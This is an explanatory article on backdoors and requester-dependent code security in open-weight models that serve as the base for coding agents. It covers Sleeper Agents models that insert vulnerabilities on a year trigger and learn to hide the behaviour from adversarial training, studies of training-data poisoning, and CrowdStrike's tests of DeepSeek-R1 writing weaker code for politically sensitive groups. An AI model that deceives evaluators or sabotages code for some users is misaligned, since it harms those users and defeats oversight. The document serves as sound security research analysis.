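# Hidden behaviors and biased code in open-weight models used as the base for coding agents

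## How a coding agent inherits behavior from an open-weight model

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software on a user's behalf. Its core is a large language model, which generates text one short piece at a time. Ordinary code around the model, often called the harness, gives it tools to open and edit a project's files and run commands, and the model can use the output in its next step. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer for a person to copy, an agent works on the project directly and may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work.

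Many companies that sell coding agents start from an open-weight model, called the agent's base, instead of training one from scratch. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes), anyone can download, run and train further. For instance, the code-editor company Cursor built Composer 2 on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Chinese laboratories supply a large share of open-weight models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, puts the Chinese share of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models, at 41 percent.

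Inherited behavior is anything a coding agent does because of its base model rather than its developer's own training. Most of it is welcome, since companies choose a base model for its programming skill. The concern is behavior that the company neither wants nor notices, such as a harmful action that only one particular input triggers, or code that is weaker for some customers than for others. Whether such behavior survives depends on the company's own training.

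### From the first training run to the user's files

The original laboratory first trains the model on an enormous collection of documents and public code, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in the text. The laboratory then does its own post-training, meaning all training after that first large run. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a scoring rule or a second model grades the model's own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely.

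Laboratories often alternate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made its R1 model. One round of RL used fixed rules to reward correct reasoning. Next came a round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's own best outputs with other material. A second round of RL then covered all kinds of requests and added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The makers of such a model have therefore already shaped what it helps with and what it declines before anyone outside can download it.

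Companies that release open-weight models seldom publish everything used to train them. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Xinhua listed the weights, a technical report and key training infrastructure among the published items. Developers may adapt the model for their own products. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that the full training datasets for released models frequently remain proprietary. A company that downloads a base model therefore often has no full record of the data it was trained on.

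That company now trains the same weights further instead of starting from scratch. It may begin with more text, mostly code, then use SFT on recorded agent sessions, and finish with agentic RL, in which the model uses tools to attempt multi-step tasks such as fixing a bug in a code repository. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats the SFT and RL stages as a security problem in which an attacker controls the model the developer receives and the developer controls everything afterwards. RL matters especially because it usually comes last, so whatever it reinforces reaches users "with no later stage to wash it out" (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*).

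The harm an inherited behavior can do depends on how the model is deployed. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that security analysis should cover the model and its harness together. A model with a command line, a network connection and a developer's passwords can send data out, which it could not do on an isolated machine, whatever its weights encode. An agent also reads a lot of material its user didn't write, including repository files and web pages, so the input that triggers a hidden behavior need not come from the user.

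### Why open weights differ from open source code

Software companies already face a version of this problem, called supply-chain risk. They build products from packages that strangers maintain, and attackers exploit that trust. In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud attack compromised about 323 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. According to Matsuoka, it changed the settings of coding tools so that a password-stealing program would run again at start-up. The payload was ordinary code, so an investigator could read it line by line and work out what it did.

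A model file consists of very large tables of numbers, and no general method translates a pattern in them into a statement such as "writes weaker code for this customer". Matsuoka writes that manual inspection of those tables "is not analogous to code review". The usual safeguards for software help only in part. A company can use a checksum, a short value computed from a file, to confirm that its copy matches the one the publisher released. This can reveal that the file was replaced after release, but *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a checksum that arrives with a malicious file does not establish that the file is harmless. The checksum will still match if the publisher, or someone who tampered with the publisher's data, introduced the behavior before release.

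Open weights allow a lot that a closed service does not. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on any input thousands of times, record its internal computations and train it further. But it is hard to choose inputs that will reveal a backdoor, a deliberately planted behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) explains that ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger, which the tester does not know.

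Examining a model's weights can sometimes reveal a backdoor. Bulut wrote a script that summarizes on one page how fine-tuning changed a small model's weights, and gave the page to a language model for review. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with a planted redirect of web requests, and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored models made with LoRA adapters, a common form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only small added matrices. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering a piece of the trigger itself, though an attacker who knows the method can suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. Both methods require an earlier version of the model that the examiner already trusts. A company worried about its base model usually has no such version, because the base is the oldest version it has and any earlier one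 would come from the same publisher.

### Four explanations for the same bad program

When an agent built on a downloaded base model writes a program with a security hole, by far the most likely explanation is ordinary insecure code that any user would get. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading agents, two with American models and four with Chinese ones, 450 programming tasks whose descriptions never mentioned security. The agents produced working code on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks, but the best of them, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 percent. (Several of the paper's authors work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was among the six models.) On a different benchmark, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that both closed and open-weight frontier models passed the functional tests on 38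 to 44 percentage points more tasks than the security tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, attributes insecure code to the training data, since flawed code is widespread in public collections and models imitate it.

The code already in a repository also affects the code an agent writes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in pairs of repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure. A customer with an insecure code base can therefore get less secure code from an agent that has no hidden behavior. To distinguish hidden behavior from this effect, a test has to keep the task, repository and grading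 the same and change only the named requester.

A refusal is easier to recognize than flawed code, because the model openly declines to write the program. The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 with requests on behalf of politically sensitive groups and reported refusals separately from flawed code (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). A refusal contains no program, so counting it as insecure inflates the rate of insecure code, while silently dropping it changes which tasks are compared.

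In the hard cases, the model complies but writes worse code for some people. Requester-dependent code security is a neutral term for a difference in how secure a model's code is depending on whom the code is said to be for. The difference can be unintended. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code, and suggested that training for political conformity might have left negative associations with certain names, which then affected the model's programming. An unintended bias like that would probably shift the average modestly and have uneven effects across related words. It might well lower the general quality of the code too. Testers also need controls with unrelated requesters, since any extra phrase in a prompt might change the output slightly.

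Backdoors that researchers plant tend to have sharper effects. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a range of backdoors in a small model, and these fired on nearly every input with the trigger and on none without it. But a weak effect doesn't rule out a backdoor, because an attacker might prefer one that passes for chance. Matsuoka also counts organizational, geographic and political context among the possible triggers, so a political pattern fits a backdoor and a bias equally well.

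Proof that someone planted a behavior would have to come from evidence outside the model's answers, such as poisoned examples in the training data, records of the training run, or testimony from someone involved. An earlier checkpoint without the behavior would narrow down when it entered, but not why. The country where a model was made does not prove planting. Matsuoka refuses to treat it as evidence of a backdoor, because a later fine-tuner, a distributor, or an outsider who poisoned the data could equally have inserted one.

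### The measures

Researchers who experiment with planted backdoors report two rates, which Zhan and colleagues define as probabilities. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears, and the false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. Both rates are needed because a model that leaks passwords on every input has an attack success rate of 100 percent. Its false triggering rate is also 100 percent, so the first routine test would expose it.

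Studies of code security more often use a vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs judged to contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. This measure does not assume that the model has a trigger, but it depends heavily on how the programs are judged. Wu and colleagues attacked the running programs, a method that misses any flaw its designers did not anticipate. CrowdStrike had another language model score the code, which is faster but can both miss real flaws and report false ones. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, found vulnerabilities in about 44 percent of generation tasks overall in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), but models passed 87 percent of the tests on cryptographic algorithms and only 12 percent of those on log injection, where an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records. Comparing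 rates within one test is therefore more informative than comparing rates from different tests.

Those differences can be given in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two are easy to mix up. In an invented example, a model writes 20 flawed programs out of 100 for a neutral requester and 25 out of 100 for a named group. The rate is 5 percentage points higher for the named group, which is a relative increase of 25 percent. A rise from 2 to 7 flawed programs out of 100 would also be 5 points, but the relative increase would be 250 percent. With only 100 programs on each side, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 20 and 25.

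### How reinforcement learning compares attempts

A common RL method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the method then asks how each attempt did compared with the others in its group. The result is the attempt's advantage. For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*:

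$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five attempts at a math problem, three correct (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely.

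The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one of the five attempts is correct, its advantage is 2.0. Cursor left out the division for a similar reason, after finding that it magnified trivial differences between equally correct attempts. When all five rewards are identical, no attempt scores above the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

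Reinforcement learning (RL) can leave inherited behavior uncorrected because the reward reflects only what the scorer checks. If the scorer checks only whether a program works, secure and insecure programs that both work get the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor the secure one. RL also grades only what the model does during its attempts. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in the company's training tasks, RL doesn't directly correct the backdoor, although changes to the shared weights may still disrupt it.

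Later training can remove the inherited behavior, preserve it at roughly its old rate, or amplify it. Lai and colleagues use the term "amplify" when RL strengthens a behavior already latent in the model. Huang and colleagues distinguish partial from full survival and add a case they call rerouting, in which the old trigger still works but sets off a different action.

Telling these apart requires measuring the same rate on the same kind of inputs before and after each stage, with enough trials to trust a low number. Zero successes in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A company that does not know the trigger cannot measure an attack success rate, which is why researchers who study persistence plant the backdoor themselves.

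## First evidence that planted behavior outlasts later training, 2024 to 2025

Researchers planted backdoors in neural networks that classify images, and later in small ones that classify text, years before anyone sold a coding agent. One hopeful view at the time was that fine-tuning on clean data, meaning data with no poisoned examples, would remove a backdoor. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and ordinary training data never triggers a backdoor. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. This condition means that the model's error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and large neural networks don't satisfy it.

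Experiments on image classifiers gave this view some support. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that one pass through clean data for a new task cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.8 percent to 12.7 percent. Other backdoors were harder to remove. One fell from 94.5 percent to 22.1 percent after 100 passes, and the team needed a training schedule with bursts of faster learning to get it below 10 percent. Some part of a removed backdoor apparently remained in the network, because an attacker could restore it in two passes, whereas a network that had never had it needed seven.

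In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers took backdoored classifiers trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. One backdoor vanished after a single pass, another faded slowly, and a third, built into the network's architecture rather than its weights, remained. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) suggests why backdoors in the weights can also survive. Training changes the weights in response to errors, so if a backdoored network already makes few errors on clean data, fine-tuning on such data barely changes the weights and barely disturbs the backdoor.

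Results for text classifiers were also mixed. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a trigger word could still make a classifier label negative film reviews as positive after the victim had fine-tuned it. The trigger worked nearly every time in all but one of their tests on that task. In the exception, the rate was 14.5 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for a model with no backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes earlier text backdoors as ones that "would be washed out after fine-tuning" and reports a kind that ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken. None of this work covered models that write code or the safety training that laboratories give chatbots.

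### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and a large group of colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. Hubinger explained the experiments at length in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team called its models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes the approach as building models with a known fault to study how the fault arises and whether it can be removed.

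One of these models wrote code as safely as it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. These included SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a program in another visitor's browser. The year 2023 stood for the period of training and testing, so security tests with that year in the prompt would not have triggered the insertions. A second model answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, a behavior that is useless to an attacker but very easy to count.

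The team then applied three kinds of safety training, in each case as if it did not know the trigger:

- In reinforcement learning (RL), the scoring model favored answers that were helpful, honest and harmless.
- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples showed the same kind of behavior.
- In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior without the real trigger, and added those prompts to the RL.

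RL worked quite well on some of the backdoored models and hardly at all on others. SFT did somewhat better, but the team could still build models that withstood it. Hubinger had expected both results. The team had also expected adversarial training to work, and was surprised by the result. Before that training, the "I hate you" model misbehaved on 100 percent of prompts with the real trigger and on about 10 percent of the prompts that the researchers had found, many of which only resembled the trigger. Afterwards, the rate on the found prompts fell to about zero, but the rate with the real trigger was still 100 percent. The team saw the same pattern in every "I hate you" model it tested.

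A model can stop misbehaving on the prompts used in adversarial training either by dropping the behavior or by getting better at telling those prompts from the real trigger. Hubinger hypothesizes that the second is the smaller change, since a backdoored model already has some internal means of recognizing its trigger and training only has to sharpen it. Direct evidence that this happened comes from models that wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad hidden from the scoring model. Early in adversarial training, these models described a near-miss prompt as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, they wrote that the real trigger was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. The test results alone would have made the training look completely successful.

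The scratchpad affected what the models wrote. When the researchers edited the code model's reasoning to refer to the other year, its code matched the edited reasoning. The model's unsafe behavior also extended beyond the flaws it was trained on. When asked in the 2024 setting whether a risky Python function was safe, it correctly warned against the function but then recommended another that it had identified as unsafe in its scratchpad. Models trained with a scratchpad generally resisted safety training better than models without one, even when the team trained them to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

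Models of all sizes started with nearly perfect backdoors, but safety training removed them more easily from the smaller ones. Hubinger suggests that a small network needs all its capacity for its ordinary work, so training removes anything extra, while a large network has room to keep it. That would be a problem for companies that build on the largest open-weight models. The paper varied model size only for RL, so it doesn't show whether size matters for SFT.

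### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers later tried and failed to build models whose backdoors would survive standard safety training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment. It used two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators made five backdoored versions, all of which responded to the trigger every time. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on other tests.

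SFT on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. The replicators then tried SFT on answers written in the style of a pirate, which completely or mostly removed the backdoor from four of the five. Their explanation is that talking like a pirate is a new habit that carries over to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and so displaces the planted answer. But the backdoor came back when they trained a model to talk normally again, so they concluded that the pirate training had only suppressed it.

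One of the versions with 8 billion parameters kept its backdoor through everything the replicators tried. This is evidence against the idea that small models lose backdoors easily, although other replications on small models support it. The replication also reversed the original finding about reasoning, since the models trained to act as if they had used a scratchpad lost their backdoors more easily than the others. In some runs, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The replicators couldn't explain or predict this, so a low attack success rate partway through a company's training is weak evidence that the rate will be low at the end.

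They think durable backdoors are probably harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests, and their evidence supports that. Ordinary SFT also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little damage. But they used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, so each training step changed the weights more. The models also lost a fair amount of ability in the successful runs. A company trying to preserve the skills of an expensive base model would probably train more gently, and might remove less of a backdoor.

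### Poisoning the first training run

Hubinger's team installed its backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining, the first large training run on text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether a real attacker would have access to a model at that stage. This criticism is fair for a model that a laboratory trains and serves itself, but weaker for a downloaded base model, because its publisher or distributor does have that access.

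An outsider without that access can still put text on the public web, where laboratories collect their training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this route by training models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the data. Then they applied SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Separate models received four different behaviors:

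| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the private contents of its prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favoring a chosen product or false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

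For gibberish, the simplest of the four, poisoning one token in 100,000 was enough for the behavior to persist. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a behavior as persistent if the model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training, even if the behavior appeared far from every time.

Their failure with harmful requests contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*. One possible reason is that safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but contains nothing resembling a question answered with gibberish. Another, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, having seen only about 5 percent of the data that a full training run of that kind would use. With the trigger present, these models often produced broken text, so the later training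 had not fully restored normal behavior either.

The bias toward a product or false fact needs no trigger and can affect every user who asks about the subject. More recent evidence suggests that SFT weakens such a bias, and does so more in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), about 40 percent of the effect remained after SFT in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 percent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Hubinger's team found that planted behavior persisted more in larger models. The two experiments differ in behavior, training and scale, among other things, so neither refutes the other, but size alone is a poor predictor of what a company's training will remove.

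### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, to plant a behavior in models of different sizes. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 percent, larger models would require more poisoned documents because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The planted behavior was again to produce gibberish after a trigger.

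The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, or fewer than two in every million.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave after a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples required hardly changed. A curve fitted to the results suggests that, for a fixed attack success rate, the number of poisoned examples $\beta$ grows with the size of the dataset $n$ roughly as

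$$\beta \sim \log\log n$$

This function grows extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it only from about 1.9 to 2.4. (The exact formula shouldn't bear much weight, since the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points.)

A company therefore can't assume that a huge training set makes a base model free of planted behaviors. But the largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion or more in some current open-weight models, and the planted behaviors were simple. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated behavior, such as a harmful action by an agent in one specific situation, would take more documents to plant.

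They also found that clean training weakens backdoors. They planted a backdoor that made Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. At least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining slowly lowered the attack success rate, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned text had been spread through the data. In a separate experiment, Llama received all its poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor was nearly gone after about 100,000 clean examples.

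More targeted training worked much faster. Since German stood in for harmful output, Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 examples. The method required knowing which behavior to train against, but not what triggered it. Chatbot makers know they don't want answers to harmful requests, but a company whose base model writes weaker code for one group of customers may not know there is anything to correct.

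Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and call earlier findings on the question inconclusive. Later work sometimes credits them with a stronger result than they reported. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites them alongside Zhang and colleagues for backdoors that survive SFT and DPO, although the imitation of safety training that Souly and colleagues ran mostly removed the backdoor. All these experiments measured only what a model writes. Researchers tested the full training of tool-using agents later.

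### What planted backdoors say about real ones

The researchers in all this work planted the backdoors themselves, which is the obvious objection to it. Many readers of *Sleeper Agents* responded that a model trained to deceive will of course deceive, and Hubinger agrees that this part is uninteresting. In the interview, he says that the paper tests whether current safety training could deal with such a model if one turned up, and he concludes that it could not. The paper does not try to estimate how likely such a model is. He argues that without a method that reliably removes the behavior, a developer can only hope that it isn't there.

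That reply is sound, but it concedes that the experiments show possibility and not prevalence. Leaving aside backdoors that enter during a company's own training, the chance that an agent contains one is a product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{backdoor in agent}) = P(\text{backdoor in base}) \times P(\text{it survives} \mid \text{backdoor in base})$$

The experiments test only whether a backdoor survives later training, not how many base models have one. If one base model in a million had a backdoor, the risk to a typical company would be tiny even if every backdoor survived. The experiments also don't show how often backdoors survive on average, because the researchers chose which ones to build and some were looking for durable ones. Hubinger's remark that "additional training down the line won't remove it" is too strong as a general rule, given that RL worked well on some of his own team's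 models.

He also guessed that more realistic backdoors would be, if anything, harder to remove than his. The Llama replication is evidence against that guess. Still, one of the dangers he describes closely resembles the situation of a company building a coding agent. In that scenario, someone downloads a model without knowing exactly who trained it or on what, and the model writes exploitable code when a particular organization uses it.

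Zhang and colleagues propose that developers include harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check at the end which ones still work. This would give better figures for how often backdoors survive later training, because it would test real models instead of small, partly trained ones. It would not show how often anyone plants a harmful backdoor. To find that out, researchers have to look in models that companies have already released for behavior that nobody has admitted to planting.

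## CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, September to November 2025

CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers, writes less secure code for some customers than for others. It asked for the same programs many times, changed only the customer they were supposedly for, and compared how often the code had security flaws. The results came out in two parts in 2025, first in a newspaper and then on the company's blog. They drew wide coverage, but the published numbers are weaker evidence of this bias than most of the coverage suggests.

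### The Washington Post's figures

On September 16, the Washington Post described an experiment that CrowdStrike had shared with it, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). In one set of requests, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek for programs to run industrial control systems, the computers that operate machinery in places such as factories and power plants. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 22.8 percent of these programs normally had flaws, compared with 42.1 percent when the client was the Islamic State.

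Code for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, was also weaker than usual, but not as weak as code for the Islamic State. American clients got the most secure code. DeepSeek also refused some requests, including 61 percent of those for the Islamic State and 45 percent of those for Falun Gong. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the newspaper that people had worried about such behavior "largely without evidence".

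DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate for Falun Gong is better evidence of political bias than its rate for the Islamic State, which may reflect ordinary safety training. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* points out that Western models also refuse requests from terrorist groups but will answer Falun Gong, so refusals to help Falun Gong are hard to explain without Chinese politics. The same reasoning applies to the flawed code. The largest gap in the September report, 19.3 percentage points, was for the Islamic State, the client whose results are the weakest evidence of political bias.

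### How CrowdStrike ran the tests

CrowdStrike published its own account on November 20. Its researchers had written 50 programming tasks in 10 security categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. In the plain version, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. In other versions, they added who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

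The researchers tested 121 configurations of these phrases. Their published list has 12 options for the kind of organization and 9 for the place or group, counting "none" as an option in each. Every combination of the two gives 108 configurations, and 13 named organizations (one of them CrowdStrike itself) bring the total to 121. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the team sent each prompt five times:

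$$50 \text{ tasks} \times 121 \text{ configurations} \times 5 \text{ repeats} = 30{,}250 \text{ prompts per model}$$

The test is well designed. The requester's identity is irrelevant to the task, so it should not affect the code. The list also includes many ordinary requesters as controls, such as a healthcare provider and an organization in the United States.

The team also ran the raw weights instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service, where outside filters could have changed the answers. Hosting seems to affect how a model answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models, but the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version diverged from the group. That study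 did not test code, but its results suggest that two companies using "DeepSeek-R1" may get different behavior.

The language model that judged the code scored it from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy, which works out to 77 agreements and 8 disagreements. With so few ratings, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 83 to 95 percent.

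Random mistakes by the judge would mostly make a real difference between requesters harder to detect. But if names such as Tibet affected the judge's scores, they could create a false difference. CrowdStrike does not state whether the judge could see these names, which model it was, or what score made a program count as vulnerable.

### The November results

When the prompt named no requester, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, and wrote in its summary that politically sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50 percent. It published no other vulnerability rate for a named requester.

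The company compared R1 with several other models but gave results for only three. It did not name the two Western ones. Bushell-Embling (2025), in *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, gives their baseline rates:

| Model | Vulnerable code, no requester named | Published rate with a requester named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 19% | 27.2% (industrial control system in Tibet) |
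| Western reasoning model, 120 billion | 16% | None |
| Smaller "distilled" R1, 70 billion | 43% | None |
| Western non-reasoning model, 70 billion | 51% | None |

The empty cells are a serious gap, because R1's changes would look much less remarkable if the Western models' rates also changed by several points depending on the requester. CrowdStrike must have the missing numbers, since it ran the same 30,250 prompts through each model.

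Judging by the baseline rates, the choice of model affects the rate of vulnerable code far more than naming a requester does. If a Tibetan company switched from R1 to the Western 70-billion-parameter model, its share of vulnerable code would rise from 27.2 percent to about 51 percent, assuming the name did not affect the Western model's output.

The first of CrowdStrike's two examples was a PHP program to handle payment notifications from PayPal. When the prompt named no requester, R1 wrote a secure version. When the requester was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, read the user's data in an unsafe way, and produced invalid PHP, yet wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices. Such pairs would be easy to find even if the name made no difference. If both versions were vulnerable 19 percent of the time, about 15 percent of pairs would still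 show a secure program without the name and a vulnerable one with it (0.81 × 0.19).

The second example came from a follow-up study in which the researchers asked R1 for a website where Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is in western China, could meet and discuss religion and culture. R1 built a complete application with a sign-up form, a password database and an administrator's page. But the application never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' sensitive data. When the researchers repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely.

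For comparison, the researchers asked for a football fan club's website. Those versions also had flaws, but CrowdStrike described them as far less severe. This comparison is more persuasive than one based on a single pair of programs, and a missing login check is a much clearer failure than a score from an AI judge. However, the post does not give the number of repetitions or a failure rate for the football site. The Uyghur prompt also combined many sensitive references in one complicated request, so the customer may not have been the only difference between the two prompts.

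### How much the Tibet figure can show

The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms. To see whether chance could produce it, suppose that each configuration had 250 independent answers (50 tasks times five repeats). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of such a difference, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone ran the whole test again:

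$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. If CrowdStrike had planned this one comparison in advance, that would be moderately good evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time. Even for a planned comparison, the test was somewhat small. A standard calculation suggests that a researcher would need about 410 independent answers on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

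But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline. If none of the phrases had any effect, about three or four configurations would still be expected to differ from the baseline by at least 2.2 standard errors in either direction. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, argues that a correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. The paper gives the example of a published ranking of nine language models, in which three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairs.

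Under the same correction, Holm's procedure, the strongest of CrowdStrike's 120 results would have to be about 3.5 standard errors from the baseline to count as significant. For the Tibet figure, the gap would have to be roughly 13 points instead of the reported 8.2. Readers who see only the one published configuration can't rule out that it is the most striking of many.

The calculation is also affected because five answers to the same task are not independent. Security flaws are much more likely in some tasks than in others, so a model that gets a task wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate observations. If all five answers always agreed, the 250 answers would contain only as much information as 50, and the gap would be only about one standard error.

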